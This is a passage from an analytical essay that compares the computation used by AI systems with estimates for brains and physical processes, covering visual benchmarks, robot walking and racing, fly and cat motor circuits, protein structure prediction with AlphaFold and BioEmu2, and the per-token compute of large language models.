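Using more computation to answer each question did not close the gap either. GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 2,896 tokens of reasoning per question at its highest setting. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it used 1e11 parameters for each token, the reasoning alone would take about 6e14 FLOP. A person who looks for five seconds uses 5e13 to 5e14 FLOP in the visual cortex by the central estimate. On these assumptions, the model uses more computation than the visual cortex and gives far worse answers. Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning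 and tools for manipulating the image brought only modest gains. Multiplying a classifier's computation by 100 or 1,000, as Carlsmith did, may therefore be the wrong way to account for what the models lack. They may need different training rather than more computation each time they run.

A smaller example comes from *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception. Four leading models were shown a picture of a person whose face pointed at the camera but whose eyes looked to the left. When asked where the person was looking, each model answered three times that the gaze was towards the observer. *HumanSightBench* cautions that a wrong answer can also come from misunderstanding the question, faulty reasoning or the program that grades the answers, and that a right answer doesn't prove that the model found the right evidence in the picture.

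Machines are better than people at some visual judgements. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial questions about a scene, including how the answer changes after something moves. On questions such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance limit, such as how many objects lie near another, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. When a movement changed which of two things was in front, people were right only 54% of the time and otherwise gave the answer that had been correct before it. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that machines have passed people at estimating distances and are still worse at noticing what matters in a scene.

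### What share of the brain a classifier replaces

Every ratio for human vision so far has relied on an estimate of the share of the brain that does the task. Carlsmith's wheelbarrow comparison challenges this whole approach, because a wheelbarrow does part of a horse's job without replacing any fraction of its legs. A very low guess, such as 1% of V1, would be a safe lower bound if the share were only hard to measure. But if no correct share exists, a low guess is no safer than a high one, and the ranges in the table look more cautious than they are.

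There is some evidence that the question makes more sense for vision than for horses. Networks that learned to recognise objects also predict the activity of real neurons in the visual cortex. Carlsmith considers data in which the picture explains about 28% of the variation in activity for half of V1's neurons, and the networks capture about half of that:

50% × 28% × 50% = 7% of the variation in V1

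That is well above his lowest guess of 1%. However, a classifier can predict a neuron's activity without doing the same work. The 7% supports the idea that classifiers and brains detect similar features, but it doesn't show how much of the brain a classifier could replace.

Researchers can avoid choosing a share by modelling an entire circuit, which the fruit fly's wiring diagram has made possible for a small part of vision. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The diagram shows which cells connect but not how each one responds, so the researchers estimated the missing values by training the network to detect movement in videos. The simulated cells then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

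The network has about 45,000 cells and 1.5 million connections. If a computer updates it 50 times a second, it takes:

1.5e6 connections × 2 FLOP × 50 updates per second = 1.5e8 FLOP/s

This is about 3,000 FLOP/s per cell, compared with 13,000 per neuron in Shor's estimate for the bee. Very simple models of neurons were enough to reproduce this circuit's behaviour, which supports the lower half of the mechanistic range rather than the much higher estimates based on dendrites. But many of the fly's visual cells respond with gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, so the result may not carry over to the human cortex.

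The fly's circuit also allows a rough comparison with ordinary software. Moravec's retina estimate used 100 calculations per detection. At that rate, a conventional program that checked all 721 points the network covers in the fly's view 50 times a second would need about 3.6e6 calculations per second, roughly one-fortieth of what the simulated circuit uses. But the fly's cells represent several directions and speeds of movement at once, and nobody has shown that such a simple program could guide a fly through the air.

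## Walking, running and balance

A four-legged robot can walk with a neural network far smaller than most image classifiers, even though natural selection has had a long time to refine the circuits that control animals' legs. Animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before humans spoke or played chess.

### How a robot walks

*Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) describes a fairly typical network, which controls a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet. At each time step, the network receives 53 numbers: the speed and rotation of the body, the command to follow, the angles of the 12 leg joints, the speeds of all 16 motors, and the network's own previous output. Layers of 512, 256 and 128 units turn these into a target angle for each leg joint and a target speed for each wheel, 16 numbers in all.

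A much simpler program then sets the torque (turning force) of each motor:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) + damping × (target speed − measured speed)

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second keeps the joint from overshooting. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) explains that this loop corrects small errors, which leaves the network to control the gait. The loop also runs much faster than the network. In *Learning Spring Mass Locomotion* (2020), the loop ran 2,000 times a second and the network 33 times.

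Many newer networks run 50 times a second. At that rate, the wheeled robot's network would need:

(53 × 512) + (512 × 256) + (256 × 128) + (128 × 16) = about 193,000 weights

193,000 weights × 2 FLOP × 50 steps per second = about 2e7 FLOP/s

The motor loop adds less than 1% to this. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a network with the same three layers that ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer that can do roughly 5e11 FLOP/s. The network controlled a four-legged robot that the researchers kicked three times, harder each time, to see how well it recovered.

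A robot that senses the terrain ahead needs more computation, although its walking network hardly has to grow. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses the same three layers for a robot that perceives the terrain, though it runs them 100 times a second. Adding 200 measurements of ground height would add only about 100,000 weights to the first layer. But the robot must also extract those measurements from its sensor data. If this took as much computation as running EfficientNet-B2 on ten pictures a second, it would need 1e10 FLOP/s, or 500 times as much as the walking network. Robots often use small, coarse depth images, which can take much less computation to process.

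Other controllers solve an optimisation problem at every control step. They use a model of the robot's physics to predict its motion over the next moments, search for the forces that best produce the desired motion, apply the first of them and start again. Suppose such a controller chooses 12 forces at each of 10 future instants, or 120 unknowns in total. One round of a standard method takes about 120³ ÷ 3, or 6e5 FLOP. Running ten rounds 50 times a second takes 3e8 FLOP/s, 15 times as much as the network. A more realistic physics model would take more computation. Engineers can avoid most of this computation by training a network to copy the optimising controller, as in *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning*, so the robot only has to run the network.

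### What walking robots can do

Four-legged robots can handle slopes and stairs without seeing them. They need vision when footholds are sparse or when they have to jump gaps or climb tall obstacles. According to *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), several have completed courses with a series of gaps and tall obstacles. Humanoids have taken longer to do this because they have to coordinate more of the body at once.

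*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports trials of a humanoid that senses the terrain ahead. It succeeded in all ten attempts at climbing stairs, all ten at descending them and eight out of ten at crossing deep gaps. A version whose training had not penalised stepping on edges succeeded in only eight, six and three of the same trials. The robot used separate networks for stairs, platforms and running, and it had to stop and stand before switching between them, whereas people can start up a staircase without stopping.

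Humanoid robots now outrun people on roads and tracks. In April 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (Associated Press, 2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot steered itself, but it hit a barricade and fell near the end, and people helped it up, according to *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (Smithsonian magazine, 2026). About 40% of the robots in the race steered themselves, and operators controlled the rest remotely. A remotely controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but CGTN (2026) reports that the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 58 minutes.

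A year earlier, only 6 of 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Operators had to guide the robots throughout that race, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

Sprinting has improved just as quickly. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) reports that all five finalists beat Bolt's time and that another robot ran 1,500 metres in under 2 minutes and 22 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. Tiangong Ultra located itself on a map instead of following the track's lines, though it isn't clear whether an operator could also intervene. The day before the final, the robot that set the previous record of 8.86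 seconds hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering, says in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the fall raised harder questions than the speed did, such as whether robots can stop safely, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

These records depend heavily on motors, light frames and cooling. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the half-marathon reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than a scientific advance. The race reports don't include how much computation the robots used, so 2e7 FLOP/s is an estimate for ordinary walking and may be too low for a record run.

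### Walking without a brain

Much of the control of an animal's legs takes place outside the brain. A fly's ventral nerve cord does roughly the job of a spinal cord, and only about 1,300 neurons carry signals down to it from the brain, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* reports that headless flies still walk backwards when researchers stimulate one type of these neurons. Stimulating another type makes intact flies turn as they walk forwards but doesn't make headless flies turn, so some manoeuvres need other signals from the brain.

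Azevedo, Lesser and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction of a female Drosophila ventral nerve cord*, found about 45 million synapses and 14,600 neuron cell bodies. With the allowances that Shor used for the honeybee, the nerve cord's computation is:

4.5e7 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 1.4e8 FLOP/s

14,600 neurons × 10,000 FLOP/s = 1.5e8 FLOP/s

The total is about 3e8 FLOP/s, with a range of 3e6 to 3e10 if the uncertainty is the same as for the human brain. This is 15 times the computation of the robot's network (range 0.15 to 1,500). The firing rate assumed here may be too low for a moving animal. If the neurons averaged ten spikes a second, the ratio would be over 200.

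Simulations of the fly's leg circuits take a similar amount of computation. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built models of about 10,000 neurons from two male flies, with 460,000 and 630,000 connections. Updating every connection 500 times a second would take about 5e8 to 6e8 FLOP/s.

Guan and colleagues then rewired the models at random in various ways to find out which parts of walking depend on the fly's actual connections. Rhythm didn't depend on them, and many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. But the real networks were better at alternating opposing muscles, so that the muscle that bends a joint relaxes while the one that straightens it contracts. The researchers scored this from the correlation between the two muscles' signals, with 1 for perfect alternation and negative values for muscles that pull together.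 The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their rewired versions scored at most 0.15 and 0.08, respectively. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent through an intermediate neuron. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, both networks' scores fell below zero.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) connected simulations of two entire fly nervous systems, each with about 160,000 neurons, to a simulated body. The legs resisted a push, and the front pair usually alternated, but the fly couldn't hold itself up or coordinate all six legs. It walked only when Muñoz Arias added an engineered walking controller, through which the simulated brain could make the fly speed up, turn or reverse.

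The failure could mean that 3e8 FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the fly. But it could also be due to the values missing from the wiring diagram, and a simulation with the right values would need no more arithmetic than one with the wrong values. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the estimate is too low.

In mammals, the spinal cord can produce stepping by itself. Harnie, Doelman and colleagues (2019), in *The recovery of standing and locomotion after spinal cord injury*, cut the spinal cords of 12 cats, which ended all communication between the brain and the hind legs. Six weeks later, eight cats could step with their hind legs on a treadmill, and ten could do so when an experimenter pinched the skin under the tail. Nine of the ten reached one metre per second, the highest speed tested. The cats could also step when the belts under their two hind legs moved at different speeds.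 All four cats that received no treatment recovered, so treadmill training wasn't necessary.

The robot's network keeps the whole body balanced, which these cats' spinal cords couldn't do. *Spinal sensorimotor circuits play a prominent role in hindlimb locomotor recovery* found that spinal circuits could not restore posture or the coordination between front and hind legs. People seem to have similar circuits, and *The physiological basis of neurorehabilitation* cites the stepping movements babies make at birth as evidence. But Harnie and colleagues note that people with an otherwise intact nervous system can't walk after losing touch and the sense of where their limbs are, and the few who recover need years of therapy and have to plan every movement consciously.

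The human spinal cord has roughly 200 million neurons. If a tenth of them control the legs, and each performs as much computation as an average brain neuron, together they perform about 2e11 FLOP/s (2e9 to 2e13).

### The cerebellum

The human cerebellum, the part of the brain that makes movements smooth and accurate, has 69 billion neurons, 80% of the brain's total. If every neuron did the same amount of computation, the cerebellum would account for 8e14 of the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s.

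But nearly all of these neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only about four inputs each, whereas a typical neuron elsewhere has thousands. Together, the granule cells receive about 3e11 synapses. The cerebellum's output comes from about 15 million Purkinje cells, which have very large dendrites and perhaps 150,000 synapses each, or about 2e12 in total. These two groups account for most of the cerebellum's synapses, but only 0.25% to 2.5% of the 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in the whole brain. At a share of 1%, the cerebellum performs 1e13 FLOP/s.

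The neuron count would matter more if a program had to check every granule cell a thousand times a second. With Izhikevich's model, those checks alone would take about 9e14 FLOP/s. That much computation seems excessive for cells that each have only four inputs to add up, and a program could skip a cell whenever no spike reaches it.

| Biological system | FLOP/s | Ratio to a walking network at 2e7 FLOP/s |
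|---|---|---|
| Fly nerve cord | 3e8 (3e6 to 3e10) | 15 (0.15 to 1,500) |
| Human spinal circuits for the legs | 2e11 (2e9 to 2e13) | 10,000 (100 to 1e6) |
| Human cerebellum, by synapses | 1e13 (1e11 to 1e15) | 5e5 (5,000 to 5e7) |
| Human cerebellum, by neurons | 8e14 (8e12 to 8e16) | 4e7 (4e5 to 4e9) |

The last three ratios compare parts of a human nervous system with a blind four-legged robot. A humanoid with cameras might need 1e10 FLOP/s, which would reduce the synapse-based ratio for the cerebellum to 1,000 (10 to 1e5).

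Walking doesn't require the whole cerebellum either. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She could walk and talk, though she hadn't walked alone until she was seven, her gait was still unsteady and her speech was slightly slurred. Other parts of her brain had her whole childhood to compensate, and adults who suddenly lose the use of their cerebellum usually do much worse. If walking uses a tenth of the cerebellum, the ratio to the humanoid with cameras is 100 (1 to 10,000). However, these figures all leave out the brainstem and the motor cortex, which also help control the legs.

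### Have robots matched animals?

Robots have matched people at running on a prepared course, if falls are not counted, and they are close on stairs. Animals also have to cross ground that gives way or slides underfoot, which a controller may detect only after the foot has moved. Some robots can cross such ground too. In 2023 Suyoung Choi and colleagues showed a four-legged robot running on a sandy beach at about three metres per second, after training it in a simulation of soft ground. But a robot trained for sand may still fail on wet leaves or ice, while a dog can usually cross all three.

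Injury is a harder test because the body changes. A standard walking network can cope with a broken joint only if its training covered something similar. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues built a six-legged robot that found a new way to walk within two minutes of being damaged, by trying gaits from a large collection it had prepared in simulation. The robot recovered much faster than the cats, but the cats had lost the connection to their brains and had no such preparation.

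Robots remain further behind in using their hands than in walking. The Beijing games included a contest in which robots had to weigh powder, fasten nails, open lids and pick up beans with tweezers. A hand has to feel when an object starts to slip and adjust its grip in time. An engineer from one hand maker nevertheless told reporters that dexterity comes down to how many ways the hand can move independently, which would make it mainly a hardware problem. That August, China's official newspaper described housekeeping and caregiving robots as still in the pilot phase. A compute ratio for walking should therefore not be applied to movement in general.

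Animals also face a harder control problem than robots do. A motor can turn a joint in either direction and produces nearly the torque it is commanded to produce. A muscle can only pull, so every joint needs at least two. A muscle's force takes tens of milliseconds to build up and depends on how stretched the muscle is and how fast it is shortening. A person has more than 600 muscles, and the signals that drive them are noisy. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the same walking controller moved the fly at 11 to 14 millimetres per second with a simple source of torque, but at only about 5 millimetres per second with realistic muscles.

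Nerves are also slow. A robot's motor loop can react to a new measurement within a millisecond, but a correction that passes through a person's brain takes around a tenth of a second. A runner at the half-marathon winner's pace covers 70 centimetres in that time. The brain therefore has to predict where the body will be, and many neuroscientists believe the cerebellum helps make these predictions. Some of the computation counted for the brain makes up for slow nerves, which the robot doesn't have. Muscles and tendons save some computation, though, because they stretch and absorb small bumps before any nerve can respond.

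Controlling more muscles adds less arithmetic than one might expect. In one of Guan and colleagues' models, the fly's leg circuits have 666 sensory neurons and 381 motor neurons. A network with that many inputs and outputs, and the same three layers in between, would have about 550,000 weights and use 5.5e7 FLOP/s. The fly's ratio would then be about 5 (0.05 to 500) instead of 15. Nobody has shown that a network this small could control a fly's legs, and any extra layers it needed would lower the ratio further.

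## Protein structure: a comparison with no brain on the other side

Every ratio so far, from chess to walking, has compared AI's computation with that of neurons. Proteins fold without neurons, and AI can predict their shapes with far less computation than simulating the folding takes. Whether this is another large gap between machines and biology depends entirely on what one counts as the biological computation.

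### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few dozen to a few thousand long. In water, most of these chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For many small proteins, the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape, so a program should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence.

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5e47, possible shapes. Trying 1e13 of them a second would take about 1e27 years, and the universe is about 1e10 years old. Real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes. They can do this because partly folded shapes tend to be more stable than unfolded ones, so random thermal motion gradually carries the chain towards its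 final shape. Since no protein tries every shape, Levinthal's number can't be used as the amount of computation biology needs when comparing it with AI.

Three better candidates are the physical folding of the molecule, the evolution that selected sequences able to fold, and the work of the scientists who determined proteins' shapes by experiment. Estimating a figure for evolution would mean treating the lives and deaths of organisms as computation, which raises problems well beyond proteins. Folding is the easiest to quantify because researchers have simulated it atom by atom.

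### Simulating every atom

A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on each atom from the positions of the others, moves every atom slightly and starts again. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about 2 femtoseconds (2e-15 seconds). Simulating a millisecond therefore takes about 5e11 steps.

Most of the arithmetic goes into the forces between pairs of atoms that share no chemical bond. Ohmura, Morimoto and colleagues (2014), in *MDGRAPE-4*, put this at about 50 operations per pair on an ordinary computer. They estimate that a typical protein simulation, with 100,000 atoms, takes about 5e9 operations per step, or 50,000 per atom. A standard test case is dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that some cancer drugs target. With the water around it, it has 23,558 atoms:

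23,558 atoms × 50,000 operations × 5e11 steps = about 6e20 operations per millisecond

Shaw, Dror and colleagues timed this simulation on one core of an ordinary processor in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009). Each step took 88.5 milliseconds, so a simulated millisecond would have taken about 1,400 years. Their supercomputer, Anton, had 512 chips designed for this one job and could simulate over 15 microseconds a day, or a millisecond in about two months. According to *The Anton 2 Chip* (2014), each of the original chips could perform at most 2.73e12 operations a second. At that rate, the 512 chips would perform about 8e21 operations in two months. This is an upper limit, since no chip works at its peak all the time. Ohmura and colleagues also warn against comparing such figures directly with those of ordinary computers. An estimate of 6e20 is at least compatible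 with that limit.

Anton's first simulation longer than a millisecond was of a small protein called BPTI. *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process* notes that the protein was already folded, though the run is sometimes mistaken for a folding simulation. Anton did fold a fragment of another protein from a fully stretched chain, in a simulation of 100 microseconds. Ubiquitin, which has 76 amino acids, was harder to fold. *Learning data-efficient coarse-grained molecular dynamics from forces and noise* reports that researchers had to heat the simulated protein to 395 kelvin (122 °C) to see it fold and unfold, in simulations totaling more than 7 milliseconds. At 6e20 operations per millisecond, that is about 4e21 operations.

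Simulations have since become much faster. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports a speed of 100 microseconds of simulated time a day for a million atoms. But much of the improvement came from putting more hardware on each chip, which finishes the same arithmetic sooner without reducing the amount of it. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) lists 528 units for calculating pair forces on each chip, compared with 32 on the original.

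### What AlphaFold needs

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's structure without simulating any motion. Its inputs are the protein's sequence, an alignment of similar sequences from other organisms, and sometimes the known structures of related proteins. One part of the network builds a table of relationships between every pair of amino acids. It repeatedly checks these relationships across three amino acids at a time, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A second part places each amino acid in space. The program then feeds its result back through the network several times to refine it.

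Jumper, Evans and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that a protein of 256 amino acids takes 0.6 minutes on a V100 chip. At the chip's peak of 1e14 FLOP/s, that is at most 3.6e15 FLOP. AlphaFold runs five versions of the network and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score, which brings the total to at most 1.8e16 FLOP.

The bacterial form of DHFR has only 159 amino acids, so predicting its structure should take less computation than this. If the protein folded in a millisecond, simulating the folding would take at least 30,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold uses. If it folded in a second, the ratio would be at least 30 million. The uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s doesn't affect these ratios. They leave out AlphaFold's training and its search for related sequences, which runs on ordinary processors.

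The contest, CASP, is a blind test in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have recently measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is 1e-10 metres), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close relative in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms. In the 2024 round, the assessors reported that predictors had not missed the overall fold of any protein domain, the compact unit from which larger proteins are built.

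Predictions are still less reliable for complexes of many chains. BioEmu2, a 2026 model from Microsoft, is about as accurate as the best openly available structure predictors, although its developers left AlphaFold 3 out of the comparison for licensing reasons. For one complex of 4,020 amino acids, BioEmu2's prediction was off by an average of 71.2 ångströms (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *BioEmu2*). The error fell to 5 ångströms when the developers gave the model a single point of contact between two chains.

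### Why the large ratio misleads

A cell spends energy making a protein chain, and some proteins need help from other molecules to fold properly, but many fold unaided in water. The forces act on all the atoms at once and the cell doesn't have to calculate them, so it doesn't perform 6e20 operations to fold a protein.

The cost of simulating the test case has little to do with folding. About nine in ten of its 23,558 atoms belong to water molecules. Simulating a box of pure water with the same number of atoms would take nearly as much arithmetic, even though nothing in it would fold. The cost of simulating a physical system therefore doesn't measure how much computation the system performs.

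The computation needed to simulate a protein also depends on the programmer's methods, which don't affect how the protein folds. Techglimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* reproduces an estimate of 1e23 instructions to simulate 100 microseconds of a system with 32,000 atoms. At 50,000 operations per atom per step, the same simulation takes about 8e19, or less than a thousandth as many. The higher estimate is for a program that calculates the force between every pair of atoms, however far apart, with 1,000 instructions for each pair. Anton's designers chose to do more arithmetic than necessary by calculating forces between individual atoms over longer distances. This roughly doubled the running time on an ordinary processor but more than halved it on Anton, whose chips handle such pairs especially well.

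AlphaFold also gives much less information than a simulation can. It predicts the chain's final shape, while a simulation can also show how fast the chain folds and what shapes it takes along the way. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network as it worked on a protein, but these show the prediction improving, and there is no reason to think the real chain passes through them.

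AlphaFold can predict a protein's final structure without simulating how it folds because it has other evidence about that structure. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so the two tend to change together over evolution. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to such patterns around 2010, as it became clear that calculations from physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy. AlphaFold relies heavily on these patterns. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, but having more than 100 adds little. It also learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that by then covered around 100,000 different proteins.

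Each of those structures took months to years of work, so the brain computation during that work is another possible numerator. If a scientist spends 2,000 hours on one structure, a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 7e21 FLOP in that time (range 7e19 to 7e23), which is at least 400,000 times what AlphaFold uses (range 4,000 to 4e7). But the scientist spends much of the time growing crystals and running instruments, and the answer comes from measuring the real molecule. Nobody could work out an unknown structure to that accuracy by thinking about the sequence for a year. The ratio is therefore mostly a comparison of prediction with measurement, and AlphaFold could not have learned to predict structures without the measurements.

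### Predicting how proteins move

A fairer comparison with simulation would require AI to predict the range of shapes a protein takes and how it moves between them. Many proteins work by changing shape, so a single structure often can't explain what they do. BioEmu, released in 2025, predicts this range for single proteins. BioEmu2 extends this to combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules, and can also predict movement. Given a starting structure and a length of time, it generates a structure the molecule might have reached by then, without calculating the motion in between.

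Gastegger and colleagues used BioEmu2 to simulate adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around two small molecules. They covered 50 microseconds in 1,000 steps of 50 nanoseconds each. A conventional simulation would need 25 billion steps, 25 million times as many. Each BioEmu2 step involves many passes through a neural network, so the saving in computation is far smaller than 25 million-fold, but they still describe the model as orders of magnitude faster than simulation. The enzyme closed in about 40% of 50 runs with the small molecules present and in none without them, as expected from its known behaviour.

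BioEmu2 saves computation, but it found only about half the states that simulations had found for single proteins and protein complexes. For the states it did find, its errors in free energy, which determines how common each state is, averaged 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole makes a state seem about five times too common or too rare relative to another. The older BioEmu remained better on single proteins, probably because its developers had also trained it on measurements of protein stability.

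Predictions of movement are even harder to verify. Nearly all of BioEmu2's training data on movement came from simulations no longer than a microsecond, so its developers call its predictions of slower processes, including folding, qualitative hypotheses. A mistake in the starting structure can also carry over into the predicted range of shapes. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) gives the example of BioEmu's predictions for pro-IL-18, the inactive form of an immune signalling protein.

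Even the successes may look better than they are. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often test these models against simulations too short to contain the rare events the models are supposed to predict. One popular measure is how far each atom strays from its average position. In a protein that switches between three long-lived shapes, this measure was almost the same for each shape as for all three together, so a model that found only one of them could pass. Short simulations can also make a good model look bad. One model seemed to have invented several states until longer simulations confirmed them.

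Olsson and colleagues also want developers to compare their models with the best accelerated simulation methods, and to count the computation used to produce the training data. BioEmu2 learned from a large set of molecular dynamics simulations, so part of its saving comes from reusing earlier computation. The model still saves computation if it works on many new molecules, but it saves less if each new kind of molecule needs more simulations. The criticism is more credible because Frank Noé, who co-wrote it, also worked on BioEmu2.

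### Simulating a brain

The same reasoning applies to brains, as an atom-by-atom simulation would show. A human brain contains roughly 1e26 atoms. At 50,000 operations per atom per step and 5e14 steps a second, simulating it would take about 2.5e45 FLOP/s. That is 2.5e30 times the central estimate of what the brain computes, with a range of 2.5e28 to 2.5e32 times. Simulating an equal mass of water would take about as much computation, so this figure doesn't measure the brain's abilities.

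Carlsmith's estimate leaves out most of this physical detail, but some higher estimates, such as the 2e21 FLOP/s from Beniaguev's network, include much of it. If other cells don't respond to that detail, these higher estimates overstate the brain's computation for the same reason that molecular dynamics overstates a protein's.

The protein comparison can't show by how much, because neurons differ from folding chains in important ways. A neuron's signals change what other neurons do and eventually what the animal does, so at least some of its activity is computation that the brain uses. A protein also folds into much the same shape every time, so a computer can predict the shape once and store it. A brain has to respond to situations it has never met, and the order and timing of its signals may help it do so.

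A program that replaced a brain might therefore be able to skip fewer steps than AlphaFold, which only has to predict the final shape. BioEmu2 is probably the closer parallel, since it has to reproduce a process as it happens. It still uses far less computation than simulation, but it misses about half of what the protein simulations found.

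## Language models and general work

Each machine compared so far does one kind of task, so most of the ratios depended on a guess about how much of the brain does that task. A large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can draft a contract, repair a program, design a ring or analyse a spreadsheet. People use sight, language, memory and planning for such work, so the whole brain's 1e15 FLOP/s is a more natural numerator here than it was for speech or chess.

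### Two operations per parameter

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Nearly all of its parameters are weights, and each weight it uses takes two FLOP per token, as in a speech recogniser.

Most large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them each time. *Kimi K3*, the description of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on each token. Only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore active at once. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the inactive ones add no arithmetic:

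FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope used the example of DeepSeek V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters out of 700 billion. At 50 tokens a second it needs:

3.7e10 parameters × 2 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 3.7e12 FLOP/s

The table adds three newer models, with sizes from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

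| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Ratio, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 3.7e12 | 270 (2.7 to 27,000) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 1.6e12 | 630 (6.3 to 63,000) |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 4e12 | 250 (2.5 to 25,000) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 1e13 | 100 (1 to 10,000) |

These figures are for short texts. In a long one, the model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones, a step called attention. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the extra arithmetic as:

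extra FLOP per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

The keys and values are lists of numbers that represent the earlier tokens, and the heads are units that search them in parallel. Kimi K3 has 24 layers of this kind, with 96 heads each. Its other 69 attention layers keep a summary of fixed size, so their computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, attention in the 24 layers takes 1.2e6 FLOP for every earlier token. After 100,000 tokens, that is 1.2e11 FLOP per new token, more than half of the computation done with the model's weights.

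Kimi models also compress stored keys and values to save memory, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention while the model is writing. With 100,000 earlier tokens, the ratio then falls from 100 to about 30 (0.3 to 3,000). With a million, the model's maximum, it falls to 4 (0.04 to 400). Prices don't reliably reflect this extra work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles its input price when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, but Anthropic's price stays the same.

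### The size of the closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Epoch AI earlier guessed, based on speed and price, that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. More recent outside guesses are about 650 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Claude Mythos 5. These rest on assumptions about how much computing power Anthropic had for training and how much memory its hardware has for running the models. At 50 tokens a second, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would use 1.3e14 FLOP/s, which gives a ratio of only 8 (0.08 to 800).

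Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the size of language models from how well they answer questions about obscure facts. A model can't deduce a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size on up to 1,400 such questions and used their scores to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction, and Li concedes that individual estimates depend on the scoring. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion when the scoring was changed and ambiguous questions were removed. Even an exact size estimate would not establish how much computation a model takes to run, because the scores follow total parameters more closely than active ones.

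### Paid projects

Tokens per second are also a poor measure of work. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, and at that speed Kimi K3.1 Pro's ratio would be 1,600 (16 to 1.6e5). But a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question. A fairer comparison is how much computation a model and a person each use to finish the same job.

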